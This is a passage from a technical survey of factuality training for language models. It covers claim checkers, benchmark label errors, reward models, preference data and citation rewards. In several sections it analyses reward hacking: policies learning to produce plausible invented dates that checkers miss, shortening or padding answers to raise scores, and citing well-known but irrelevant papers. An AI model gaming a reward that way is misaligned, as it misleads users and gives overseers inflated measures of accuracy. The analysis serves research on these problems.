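Some of the apparent errors come from wrong or ambiguous labels in the benchmark. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, assembled 1,749 items from 14 datasets, including those in LLM-AggreFact, and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous items, about 16 percent of the total. One ambiguous item depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. Before the cleanup, MiniCheck-7B outscored OpenAI's o1 by 73.4 to 72.7 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two labels. Afterwards, o1 led by 85.4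 to 81.2. People reviewed an item only if some model disagreed with its label and judge models approved that model's reasoning, so wrong labels that all the models agreed with would have stayed in.

The corrections particularly affect the news summaries, cutting the number labeled "unsupported" from 47 to 21. Bad labels may therefore partly explain the low catch rate on news summaries in Hobbs and Hinson's test.

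Checkers also do worse on material unlike their training data. On FinDVer, a test on financial documents, MiniCheck-7B was right 69.2 percent of the time, and *FISCAL* (2025) raised this to 75.6 percent by training it on synthetic financial claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that five leading metrics disagreed with each other and were biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that drew on distant parts of a document. Training a policy with such a checker can reward it for staying close to the source's wording, even when a paraphrase would be clearer.

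### Training the checker by reinforcement learning

The checker can itself learn from a reward. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a checker to search for evidence up to three times and then label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A correct label earns 2 points only if the checker also found all the evidence that annotators had listed, and 1 point if it found more than half. The checker also gets up to 1 point for the overlap between its evidence and the annotators' list, and 1 for correct formatting.

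Suppose three sentences together establish when the treaty was signed. The checker finds two of them, adds an irrelevant one, and gives the right label. It earns 1 for the label, 0.5 for the overlap and 1 for the format, or 2.5 out of 4. If it had found only one of the three and cited nothing else, the label would earn nothing, to discourage lucky guesses, and the total would be 1.33. The exception is "not enough information", which always earns 2 points when it is the right label.

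He and colleagues report that training improved label accuracy by up to 22 percent. They had kept only examples that GPT-4o answered perfectly, about 70 percent of the data. This removed bad labels but probably also many hard cases.

In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter checker that writes out matching passages, its reasoning, a verdict and the type of error. A reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise brought no improvement in 350 steps. Yuan and colleagues say this was because most answers in a group scored alike, which left the checker nothing to learn from. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their report that about 37 percent of sampled answers earned the reward. At that rate, only about 2.5 percent of groups of eight would have identical scores if the samples were independent.

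They then gave most of the weight to the written passages and reasoning, and only 15 percent to the verdict. F1 rose from 64.9 to 69.0 on the cleaned benchmark from Seo and colleagues, still well below MiniCheck-7B's 81.2. The score for matching passages reached 0.997 out of 1, but it mostly measures whether the checker filled in the required fields with text of a suitable length, so a quotation that doesn't bear on the claim would pass. The trained checker also labels too many claims unsupported, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a reward that offers more ways to earn points on negative verdicts. If this checker were used to train another model, that model would lose credit for supported detail.

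### Reward models and judges that compare whole answers

Some reward models and judges compare whole answers instead of checking individual claims. Three benchmarks, including *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), test whether they pick the right answer. *RAG-RewardBench* uses questions with retrieved documents and includes cases where the sources conflict or the model should abstain. In its original evaluation, the best of 45 reward models chose the preferred answer less than 80 percent of the time.

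*ContextualJudgeBench* (2025) contains 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied text. It compares the answers first on whether a refusal is appropriate, then on faithfulness to the text, then completeness, then concision. A judge sees each pair in both orders and must pick the right answer both times, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The best judge at publication, o1, scored about 55 percent. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do considerably better.

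*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. Its factuality part supplies no source documents, so the model can detect errors only from what it learned in training, which tests knowledge more than grounding. A model could do well on it and still prefer the treaty draft with the invented date, because nothing it learned in training would contradict the date.

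### Supported, or merely not contradicted

So far the checker has asked whether evidence supports a claim. It can instead ask whether evidence contradicts it. Suppose that the pages available to the checker give only the decade of the signing:

| Claim about the treaty | Reward for support | Reward for no contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in the 1980s | 1 | 1 |
| Signed on 14 March 1987 (invented) | 0 | 1 |
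| Signed on 14 March 1987 (true, but the search missed the page that gives the date) | 0 | 1 |
| Signed in 1992 | 0 | 0 |

The checker cannot distinguish the two middle rows, so neither rule can separate them. A reward for support penalizes both the true date and the invented one, while a reward for the absence of contradiction credits both.

Most claims that fail the support test fall into this gray area. When annotators compared 320 claims with search results for *VERISCORE*, they found 55 percent supported, 2.8 percent contradicted and about 42 percent inconclusive. Switching from the first rule to the second would raise the pass rate from 55 to at least 95 percent. Because so few claims were contradicted, *VERISCORE* merges the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class.

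Better evidence makes contradictions easier to find. When Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims from a search-based model against Wikipedia, 43 percent were each contradicted by a single sentence. Another 23 percent were unsupported because pages that should have mentioned the fact did not. The model had credited the actress Julia Faye with a role in *Cleopatra*, but her page didn't mention the film and the film's page didn't mention her. A rule that rejects only explicitly contradicted claims would accept this one.

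Chen, Asai and colleagues chose the no-contradiction rule for their all-or-nothing reward. They searched the web using an existing answer to each prompt, collected up to ten pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. Having several pages makes it more likely that one gives the true date and contradicts a false one, but the pages may still not mention obscure details. They also tried scoring each answer by the share of its claims that no page contradicted, but the policy trained on this score produced correct statements that were less relevant to the question.

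The support rule favors well-known facts because search engines find pages about them more easily than pages about obscure ones, so a policy can raise its reward by sticking to what is widely documented. I'd accept that bias for a developer who mainly wants to stop invented dates, since a reward that credits every date the pages don't mention wouldn't train the policy to write "in the 1980s" instead of an exact year.

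### What checker errors do to the score

Suppose that half of a policy's claims are true and half are false, and that the checker accepts 90 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. Of 1,000 claims it accepts 450 true and 100 false. The measured score is 0.55, and 18 percent of the accepted claims are false. In general, if a share $p$ of claims is true and the checker accepts true claims at rate $a$ and false ones at rate $b$, then

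$$\text{score}=ap+b(1-p),\qquad \text{false share of accepted claims}=\frac{b(1-p)}{ap+b(1-p)}.$$

Real checkers can do worse. Decision model A in the table above accepts 89.5 percent of supported claims and 32.2 percent of unsupported ones. If half the claims in an answer are supported, the model gives it a score of 0.61, and 26 percent of the claims it accepts are unsupported.

If $a$ and $b$ stayed fixed, a developer could correct the score for these errors by computing the share of claims that are true as $(\text{score}-b)/(a-b)$, which gives $(0.55-0.20)/0.70=0.5$ in the first example. With the same $a$ and $b$, training that made 80 percent of the claims true would raise the score to 0.76 and cut the false share of accepted claims to about 5 percent.

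But $b$ is an average over different kinds of false claim, and training can change the mix. If 400 of the 500 false claims are crude and pass 5 percent of the time, and the other 100 are plausible and pass 80 percent of the time, the checker still accepts 100 false claims in total. A policy that hasn't learned the treaty's date can't easily switch to the true one, but it can learn to produce plausible false dates. If all 500 false claims become plausible, the checker accepts 400 of them. The score then rises from 0.55 to 0.85, and the false share of accepted claims rises from 18 to 47 percent, although the policy makes as many false claims as before.

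Which of these happens depends on what the policy can learn more easily. True claims still get slightly more reward than plausible inventions, 0.9 against 0.8 on average, so a policy that knows the fact or has it in a passage should learn to state it. If it has neither, inventions that the checker misses get the most reward, unless the policy can get as much by being less specific. A checker's accuracy on a benchmark won't show this shift, because the benchmark's claims don't change as the policy learns. To detect it, developers need people to label new samples of the policy's claims during training.

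## Preference data and reward models that take evidence into account

A rater who compares two answers about the treaty has to look for evidence before rejecting the invented date. Developers can remove most of that work by showing the evidence next to each answer. The rater then only has to read a few lines and decide whether they support the claim, and a reward model can learn from these decisions.

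### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) give an early and unusually complete account of such a design in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, is a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher that answers a question and supports the answer with one quotation. It sends the question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes an answer, a page title and a passage from that page as a single string of text. The software restricts the passage to an exact stretch of the page as GopherCite writes it, so GopherCite can't make up a quotation, though it can pick an irrelevant one.

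No good training data existed in this format. The team prompted Gopher with a few examples to write tens of thousands of answers, and kept about 5,000 that contractors rated highly. After only 60 training steps on these, the model quoted word for word about 75 percent of the time even without the constraint.

Raters then compared pairs of answers, each with its quotation. Before choosing, they marked every answer on two points:

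- An answer is *plausible* if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- An answer is *supported* if the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. If the rater needs any further information, or happens to know that the answer is false, it is unsupported.

The mark for support catches invented dates. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines about closed shops and silent streets, with no date in them. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported. The mark for plausibility catches answers that are supported by their quotations but don't explain what was asked. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page with the same statement.

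The reward model, a smaller member of the Gopher family with 7 billion parameters, learned from 33,242 rated pairs. Its training loss is the average of two parts:

$$\tfrac12\big[-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big]+\tfrac12\big[-s\log\hat s-(1-s)\log(1-\hat s)\big].$$

The first part is the usual comparison between the chosen answer's reward $r_c$ and the rejected answer's reward $r_r$. In the second part, $s$ is 1 if raters marked an answer both plausible and supported and 0 otherwise, and $\hat s$ is the model's predicted probability that $s = 1$. Comparisons alone don't show whether the preferred answer was any good, because raters have to pick one or declare a tie even when both answers are unsupported. The second part adds that information, but it affects the reward only indirectly, because the system later uses the preference score and not $\hat s$.

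The extra marks matter because raters' preferences can depend on things other than the evidence, even when raters can see it. When raters compared GopherCite's answers with human-written ones, they often chose based on an answer's structure rather than its content.

Menick and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. In reranking, the system samples up to 64 answers and shows the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to maximize the reward, with a KL penalty. Human raters judged the results on 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5, a collection taken from Reddit. The table gives the share of answers they marked both plausible and supported.

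| Method | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, single answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| After reinforcement learning, single answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

For comparison, the factual dataset's own answers and evidence scored 83.5 percent. Each figure has a margin of error of six to eight points.

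Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning did. Combining them gave the best result on explanations, but reranking alone did at least as well on factual questions. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the policy's answers more alike, so there was less variety among the 64 samples to choose from. They had also trained the policy on a higher proportion of explanation questions. A drawback of reranking is that the system must write and score dozens of answers for every question.

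A system can also use the reward to decide when to abstain. GopherCite replies "I don't know" if its best answer's reward falls below a threshold. When it declined about 30 percent of questions, more than 90 percent of its remaining factual answers and more than 80 percent of its explanations passed. Out of 100 factual questions, it would give about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, instead of 80 and 20 if it answered them all. It isn't obvious that one threshold should work for all questions, because comparisons determine only the difference in reward between answers to the same question. The plausible-and-supported marks may have made rewards comparable across questions.

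Raters and the reward model received the quotation and the page title but not the rest of the page, so neither could detect whether the next paragraph retracted the quoted claim. A single quotation can't prove some true statements, such as that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A supported answer can also be false, as the system's results on trick questions showed.

Two other systems from the same period gave raters slightly different things to check. Menick and colleagues explain that WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to browse the web, can link several quotations to the claims in one longer answer, and that raters assess the answer as a whole. This suits questions that no single passage can answer, but it gives raters more to verify at once. Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent from later in 2022, applied GopherCite's method to conversation. When a reply used a search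 excerpt, raters saw the excerpt beside it. In a separate task, they checked replies against a list of rules.

### Automatic labels

Human checking is slow even with help. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite about nine minutes as the time a professional needs to fact-check one biography. They used software to label the preference pairs instead, and tried two ways of scoring an answer.

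One score, FActScore, relies on Wikipedia, while the other uses no source. For the second score, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a small Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. A treaty's date would score 0.05 if the model gave 20 different days, and 1 if it gave the same wrong day every time. The procedure also doesn't compare the most common answer with the claim itself, so the score measures the model's confidence about the claim's topic, which is only loosely related to whether the claim is right.

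To build the pairs, Tian and colleagues collected ten model-written biographies for each of 296 people and compared all 45 possible pairs per person. The biography with the higher score became the chosen one. This produced up to 13,320 pairs, on which they ran DPO. The results for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), in facts per biography, were:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
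|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% |

Training on FActScore pairs made the model state more correct facts and fewer wrong ones, while training on confidence pairs mainly reduced the wrong ones. In the first result, FActScore both ranked the training pairs and counted the facts, so Tian and colleagues checked it independently by having people rate an earlier Llama model before and after training. The human ratings confirmed most of the improvement. On biographies, accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent by the human count and from 67 to 92 percent by FActScore, so the gains were about equal. On medical questions, accuracy rose 18 points by the human count and 27 by FActScore, so the metric overstated the gain by about half.

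### How accurate examples can teach fabrication

The biographies in those pairs came from a model that had no documents to draw on. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead gave Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) passages from Wikipedia, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4 percent. They then used these biographies as the chosen answers for training the same model to write without passages.

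| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | FActScore | Correct / wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no training) | (no training) | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| The model's own, higher FActScore | The model's own, lower FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| Written with passages | The model's own | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The model trained on the most accurate biographies was by far the least accurate. Fine-tuning by plain imitation of the same biographies also gave a slightly lower FActScore than imitating the model's own output (35.7 percent versus 37.9 percent). Lin and colleagues think this is probably because the more accurate biographies contained facts that were new to the model.

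The treaty example shows how that could work. Suppose the chosen answer states the true day of the signing, which appears in a second document that the policy isn't given. The policy may memorize this date, which doesn't help with any other treaty. But the pair also teaches it that an answer with an exact day beats one with a decade, and this lesson carries over. The policy then gives an exact day for the next treaty without information to support it. The same mechanism might explain the rise in fabricated citations after supervised fine-tuning in Naboulsi's study.

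Lin and colleagues built their full method, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, around this finding. The model first sorts instructions into those that call for facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Fine-tuning then trains it on its own earlier answers to the factual instructions and on human answers to the rest. DPO follows, using a mix of two sets of preference pairs. For about 18,600 pairs, the fine-tuned model itself scored how well the answers follow instructions. For about 4,200 others, a separate check scored factuality by comparing the answers, claim by claim, with ten retrieved passages.

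Keeping the two scores separate helped. Ordinary training produced biographies with an average of 24.6 correct and 35.0 wrong facts, while the full method produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong. A GPT-4 judge rated the full method's answers to general instructions as highly as the ordinary model's. When Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary fine-tuned model on only factuality pairs, its biographies also became more accurate, but the judge preferred its general answers only 40.8 percent of the time.

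These improvements came from a weak checker, whose ranking of answers by number of errors had a correlation of only 0.34 with a ranking based on human annotations. Choosing the best and worst of four answers may have reduced the noise, since a checker is less likely to confuse the extremes. The final figures come from FActScore and the GPT-4 judge, without human ratings of the trained models.

### Shorter answers and better answers

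A model can reduce the number of wrong facts in an answer by stating fewer facts. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of its five most reliable claims about a person right, and 60 percent of the next ten. An answer with all 15 claims has a support precision of 72 percent. Stopping after five raises precision to 95 percent, but the reader gets 4.75 correct facts on average instead of 10.75. If preference pairs are ranked by precision, DPO can teach the model to write shorter answers without making its individual claims more accurate.

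Lin and colleagues measured such an effect. Ordinary preference training lengthened the fine-tuned model's biographies by 22 percent, while factuality pairs alone shortened them by about 5 percent. The full method's biographies contained 5.2 fewer facts than the ordinary model's. By a rough estimate, deleting that many facts at random from the ordinary biographies would have removed about three errors, but errors fell by 6.5. So brevity can explain roughly half of the reduction in errors, but not the small rise in correct facts.

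The usual remedy is to match the lengths of the two answers, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did. But matching discards many pairs, and answers of equal length can still differ in content. An answer that pads five safe claims with general remarks can be as long as one with 15 claims, and DPO would then train the policy to pad. Matching the number of claims as well would prevent this but leave even fewer pairs.

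Lin and colleagues used a looser safeguard. They dropped any factuality pair whose answers differed by more than half a point on the five-point scale for following instructions. This removes pairs in which the accurate answer is much less useful. Tian and colleagues reported the number of correct facts alongside precision, which makes shortening visible but doesn't prevent it.

### Stronger models as labelers

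Later projects hand the labeling to a stronger general model. In *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini compared 35,000 pairs of answers. The answers came from 12 models and covered three tasks: answering questions from web passages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarizing news articles. For each pair, o3-mini judged four things:

- Hallucination: whether the answer adds anything that the supplied text doesn't contain.
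- Comprehensiveness: whether it uses all the relevant material.
- Verbosity: whether it is concise.
- Attribution: whether it refers to its sources (for the web questions only).

It then picked an overall winner, with instructions to give the first two criteria more weight. An answer that covers the whole treaty but adds an invented day could therefore lose on hallucination and still win overall because it is more comprehensive.

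An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these preferences agreed with o3-mini on 84.3 percent of held-out pairs. The best of ten existing reward models agreed on 75.9 percent, even though several score above 90 percent on tests of chat, safety or reasoning. Zhang and colleagues then had two small policies write 16 answers to each prompt and trained the policies on the answer with the highest reward.

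The three judges gave similar results. For the policy built on Mistral-7B, the reward model preferred the new answers in 69.2 percent of comparisons, o3-mini in 68.4 percent and human annotators in 66.0 percent. The humans saw only 150 comparisons, so the 95 percent margin of error on their figure is nearly eight points either way. All three judges scored overall preference, so the figures can't be used to tell whether the policy makes fewer unsupported claims or just covers more of the material. The labels agreed with human choices 81 percent of the time. When asked to review its verdicts, o3-mini confirmed 97 percent of them, but this is weaker evidence because Zhang and colleagues showed it the earlier verdict before asking.

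In that project o3-mini had the source text in front of it. F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, relies on a labeler without one. The yes-or-no labels that it uses to correct pairs come from GPT-4o-mini, which reads a question and an answer and decides from memory whether the answer is factual. The method also adds a margin to the DPO loss for pairs with one factual and one faulty answer:

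$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda)\big),$$

where $m$ is how much the policy has shifted toward the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, and $\lambda$ is usually 100. Ordinary DPO loses interest in a pair once the policy has learned it. With $\beta=0.1$ and $m=50$, a pair has less than 1 percent of its maximum influence on the next update. The margin keeps that influence at 99 percent, so training goes on widening the gap.

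On a test set drawn from the same data, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.424 to 0.084, while ordinary DPO lowered it only to 0.302. But GPT-4o-mini also judged this test, and the rate is the share of answers it scored below 5 out of 10, though its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, the same model's rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030 with the same judge.

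The judge's factuality score also covers more than accuracy. In one published example, an answer that went along with a request to break a government agency's encryption received 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and a refusal received 9. Part of the improvement may therefore be better behavior on harmful requests. The labeling instructions also require GPT-4o-mini to mark an answer as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable. "Signed in the 1980s" could fail for vagueness, and the method would then choose an answer that invented the exact day if that answer passed.

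Better evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, whose multiple-choice version needs no judge. On that version, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0 to 58.5 percent, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2 percent. This supports the idea that correcting the preference pairs helps a model prefer true statements, but it doesn't show whether the model adds unsupported detail when it writes freely.

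A label for the whole answer also doesn't show which part is faulty. In 10,000 of F-DPO's 45,000 pairs, both answers were faulty, and the method promoted one of them anyway. Removing these pairs raised the hallucination rate in three of five models and lowered it in two. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels individual sentences. The policy learns only from the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one, so training no longer reinforces errors in the chosen answer. A sentence that combines Geneva with an invented day would still get a single label. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) aims to make the labels less dependent on any one checker.

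### What a reward model can remember and what it must look up

Training can teach a reward model that a quotation without a date doesn't support a date, that a summary shouldn't contain names missing from the article, and which widely known statements are true. The model still needs the evidence as an input each time it scores an answer, because the evidence differs from case to case. If the score is computed from only the question and answer, "14 March 1987" as the date of a signing gets the same score whether the passage given to the policy contains that date or only the decade.

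Looking things up doesn't automatically improve the reward, though. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, combine an ordinary preference model with programs that check particular properties. The total reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,a_i(x,y),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the preference score and each $a_i$ comes from one checking program. Here $\lambda$ is just the weight of the preference score, and Peng and colleagues set all weights to 1. A language model decides which checks a question needs. The factuality check compares two answers, lists the facts on which they differ, gathers evidence on those facts and scores both answers. This is much cheaper than checking every claim. If both answers place the signing in Geneva but give different days, only the day needs checking. If both give the same invented day, the check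 never looks at it.

The evidence can come from Google or from the checking model's memory, and memory did better overall. On a set of hard knowledge questions, the preference model alone picked the right answer 51.9 percent of the time. Adding checks by GPT-4o mini raised this to 68.2 percent when the checks relied on its memory and to 60.7 percent when they used Google. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused errors in the checks. With a weaker model, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), searching helped slightly on the same questions. So memory can be the better source for facts that the checking model recalls reliably, but it can't replace a passage that the answer is supposed to follow.

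They also used the combined reward to choose DPO pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with an answer key, the model scored 54.8 percent before training. Training on pairs chosen by the preference model alone lowered the score to 51.6 percent, while training on pairs chosen with the checks raised it to 55.3 percent. The main effect of the checks was to prevent the drop in accuracy that preference training caused without them.

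*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) is a clearer example of giving the reward model evidence, in this case for answers about images. Annotators compared two answers and marked which had fewer hallucinations about the image. A reward model trained on these choices has to read the image itself, and if it misreads the same details as the policy, it will reward the policy's mistakes. The researchers therefore gave the reward model extra text about the image, such as a caption. It can then reject an object that the caption rules out, even if it would have missed the error from the image alone.

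Withholding the caption from the policy doesn't cause the problem that Lin and colleagues found when chosen answers contained facts their model hadn't learned. A reward model with extra evidence only scores what the policy has written, so it never adds unfamiliar details to the text that the policy learns from. In the treaty case, it could use a document that the policy wasn't given to reject a wrong day and favor the decade. It could still reward a lucky guess if the day that the policy invents matches the one in the document.

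## Rewards for citations that exist and support the claim

As with GopherCite, a developer can require the policy to name its own evidence. The policy writes "The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in the 1980s" and cites passage 1. The checker then compares the sentence with that passage instead of searching for evidence itself. Such a citation faces three tests, each harder to pass than the one before:

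- Existence: the passage, paper or web page is real.
- Support: its content supports the sentence.
- Origin: the policy drew the sentence from it, rather than writing the sentence from memory and finding a matching source afterwards.

A database lookup can establish whether a cited source exists. Establishing whether the source supports the claim requires a checker that compares the claim with the source's text. Whether the model took the claim from that source depends on how it produced the sentence, which the finished answer doesn't show.

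### Rewarding existence alone

In a Stanford student project, *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal tried only the weakest of these requirements. He trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) to answer medical questions with references. The model had no search tool, so every reference had to come from memory. A program looked up each one in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two databases of scholarly publications, and accepted it if a record matched closely enough. In a test on 47 references, the program accepted no fake ones and rejected about 8 percent of the real ones.

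If $V$ of an answer's $N$ references are real, and $k$ of its $S$ sentences have no citation, the reward is

$$R=\frac{V-2(N-V)}{N}-0.1\,\frac{k}{S}.$$

A fabricated reference costs twice as much as a real one earns. An answer with no references gets −1.

After 750 training steps, the share of fabricated references in answers to 40 new questions had fallen from 85.5 to 76.7 percent. With longer training, it rose again, to 78 or 79 percent at step 1,000, depending on the learning rate, and to 79.7 percent by step 1,479. This increase is small enough to be chance, but a 3-billion-parameter model also did best at step 750. Goyal favors the explanation that the policy had drifted so far from the original model that it was forgetting real references.

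The counts are less encouraging than the percentages. Across 160 answers, the number of real references rose from 168 to 287, mostly because the policy gave slightly more references per answer. The average answer still contained about 5.9 fabricated references, down from 6.2.

The formula can also favor answers without references. If a share $v$ of an answer's references is real, the answer earns $3v-2$ (ignoring uncited sentences). When $v$ is under one third, this is less than the −1 earned by an answer without references. At step 750, $v$ was 23 percent, so an answer without references would have scored better than the average answer. The policy kept citing, perhaps because almost all its sampled answers contained references, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples.

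Training did change what the policy cited. The share of references with a DOI, a code that identifies one publication, fell from 54 to 14 percent. This removed a detail that the model often got wrong, much like writing "the 1980s" instead of "14 March 1987". The policy also cited famous papers more often, which made its answers on obscure topics worse. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that subject. The trained model cited well-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which exist but don't answer the question.

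Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, without such training, fabricated 68.5 percent of its references. In this setting, a larger memory helped more than the reward did.

### Citation recall and precision

When the policy works from supplied passages, software can guarantee existence by rejecting any citation that doesn't match one of them. That leaves support, which researchers usually measure with two scores from a benchmark called ALCE:

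- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation counts only if the sentence passes the recall test. In addition, either the cited passage must support the sentence alone, or the other cited passages must fail to support it without this one.

Suppose passage 1 says the treaty was signed in Geneva in the 1980s. Passage 2 says one country's parliament ratified it, and passage 3 says the other country's did.

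| Sentence | Passages cited | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in the 1980s. | 1 and 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Both parliaments later ratified it. | 2 and 3 | Yes | 2 and 3 |
| The signing took place on 14 March 1987. | 1 | No | None |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67 percent. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60 percent. The first sentence's citation of passage 2 does not count because passage 1 supports the sentence on its own.

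*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns both scores into training signals. Each sentence earns 0.2 if it is supported and loses 0.2 if it isn't. Each citation earns or loses 0.2 in the same way, and each item on an answer key earns 0.2 if the answer contains it and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. If the key lists Geneva and the 1980s, the answer in the table earns 0.2 for its sentences, 0.2 for its citations and 0.4 for covering the key, for a total of 0.8. Deleting the sentence with the invented date raises the total to 1.2. Replacing it with another supported and correctly cited sentence raises the total to 1.6, even if the question doesn't call for it. A cap of 200 tokens per answer limits how much the policy can gain by adding such sentences.

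Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a supported "Geneva" and an invented date get equal credit. Huang and colleagues used an older reinforcement learning algorithm and placed each reward at the end of the text that earned it. The reward for a citation goes to its closing bracket, the reward for a sentence to its last token, and the reward for covering the answer key to the end of the answer.

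They also used the rewards to search for good examples. The model extends eight partial answers by one sentence at a time, trying two continuations for each, and keeps the eight best. The finished answer with the highest reward becomes training material. The best results came from training on these examples first and then applying reinforcement learning. On ELI5, the collection of requests for explanations, they were:

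| Model | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answer key covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), prompted | 50.9% | 47.6% | 13.5% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion), imitating ChatGPT | 49.7% | 45.7% | 12.0% |
| The same, then trained with one total reward per answer | 55.6% | 50.6% | 11.2% |
| The same, then trained with rewards for each part | 60.9% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

The same functions compute these scores and the rewards, so the table may overstate the improvement. On questions whose answers are lists of names, citation recall rose by less than one point.

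Using only one type of reward gave worse results than using all of them. With only the reward for covering the answer key, citation recall on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, was 49.5 percent, compared with 77.7 percent with all the rewards. With only the citation rewards, coverage of the answer key on the list questions was 12.6 percent, compared with 17.5 percent with all the rewards.

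On a separate set of specialist questions, the answers became easier to verify but not noticeably more accurate. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3 to 66.1 percent, while FActScore hardly changed, from 83.5 to 83.8 percent.

Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the best model. Their percentages are consistent with 19 citation errors: 12 misreadings of the cited passage, six irrelevant citations, and one case where the model took a fact from one passage and cited another. In one misreading, the model listed "Kiske" as one of the singer Michael Kiske's bands, though the passage describes it as an album.

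### Penalizing bad citations

A reward could give credit for good citations without deducting for bad ones. Sim, Pala and colleagues tested this in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), using a method called Ground-GRPO. They trained models first on 300 questions that the supplied documents could answer, then on 3,000 questions, half of which the documents couldn't answer.

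On an answerable question, the policy earns 0.5 for attempting an answer and 0.5 for each correct statement. Each correct statement earns another 0.5 if its citation supports it and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns up to 1 and answering earns nothing. All answers can also earn points for correct formatting.

The full reward improved citations in most of the models tested. For example, it raised Qwen3-8B's citation F1, which combines recall and precision, from 74.7 to 88.0 on ASQA.

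Without the deduction for bad citations, Qwen3-8B answered almost every question. On QAMPARI, the set of list questions, its score for abstaining on the right questions fell from 67.96 to 22.78. The paper's discussion calls this a citation score, but its figure and results table list it as the abstention score, and the value matches that label. The abstention score averages two F1 values, one for answering and one for abstaining. Only 295 of the 1,000 questions were answerable, so a model that answers all of them gets 45.56 for answering and 0 for abstaining, which averages to 22.78.

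The drop therefore shows a loss of abstention but doesn't establish how good the remaining citations were. The reward formula suggests why a citation penalty would affect abstention. Suppose half the questions are answerable from the documents, but the policy can't distinguish them from the rest. On the answerable questions, it lists five correct items with bad citations. With the penalty, the bad citations cancel the reward for the items, so answering scores 0.5 on answerable questions and 0.25 on average, while always abstaining averages 0.5. Without the penalty, answering averages 1.5.

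When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty for bad citations, the smaller Qwen3-4B hardly changed how often it abstained. But it had almost no room to abstain less, since it already answered 99.8 percent of the QAMPARI questions with the penalty in place. Llama 3.1 (8 billion) answered every question despite the penalty. Both results are for versions that answer without writing out their reasoning first. The reasoning versions generally abstained more after training. A penalty for bad citations can evidently encourage abstention, but it doesn't ensure that a model learns to abstain.

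### Citing cells in a table

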